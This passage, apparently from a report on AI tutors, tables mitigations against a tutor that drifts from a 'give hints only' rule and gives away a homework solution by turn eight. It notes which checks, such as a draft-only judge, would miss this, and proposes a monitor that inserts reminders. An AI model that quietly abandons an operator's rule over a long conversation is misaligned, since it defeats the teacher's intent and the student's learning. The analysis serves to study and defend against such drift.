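| Repeating the rule | Put "give hints only" next to the latest request | Whether a worked example with other numbers breaks the rule |
| A new conversation with a summary | Remove the half-finished solution | The summary may lose the rule, or what the student already understands |
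| Safety training on whole conversations | Teach it to weigh the whole exchange, if the training includes tutoring | Existing training targets harmful requests, and homework isn't one |
| Topic training | Turn away unrelated questions | Every message was about the homework |
| A judge that reads only the draft | Stop the finished answer at turn eight, if it has the homework problem | The worked example at turn six looks like ordinary teaching |

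A more specific reminder might come closest. After turn six, a monitor could insert a reminder that the tutor has shown the whole method and should ask the student to do the next step. This kind of reminder was the most effective in the ADHD simulations, but it is untested in tutoring. The monitor would also need to be given a list of what the tutor is allowed to reveal that day.
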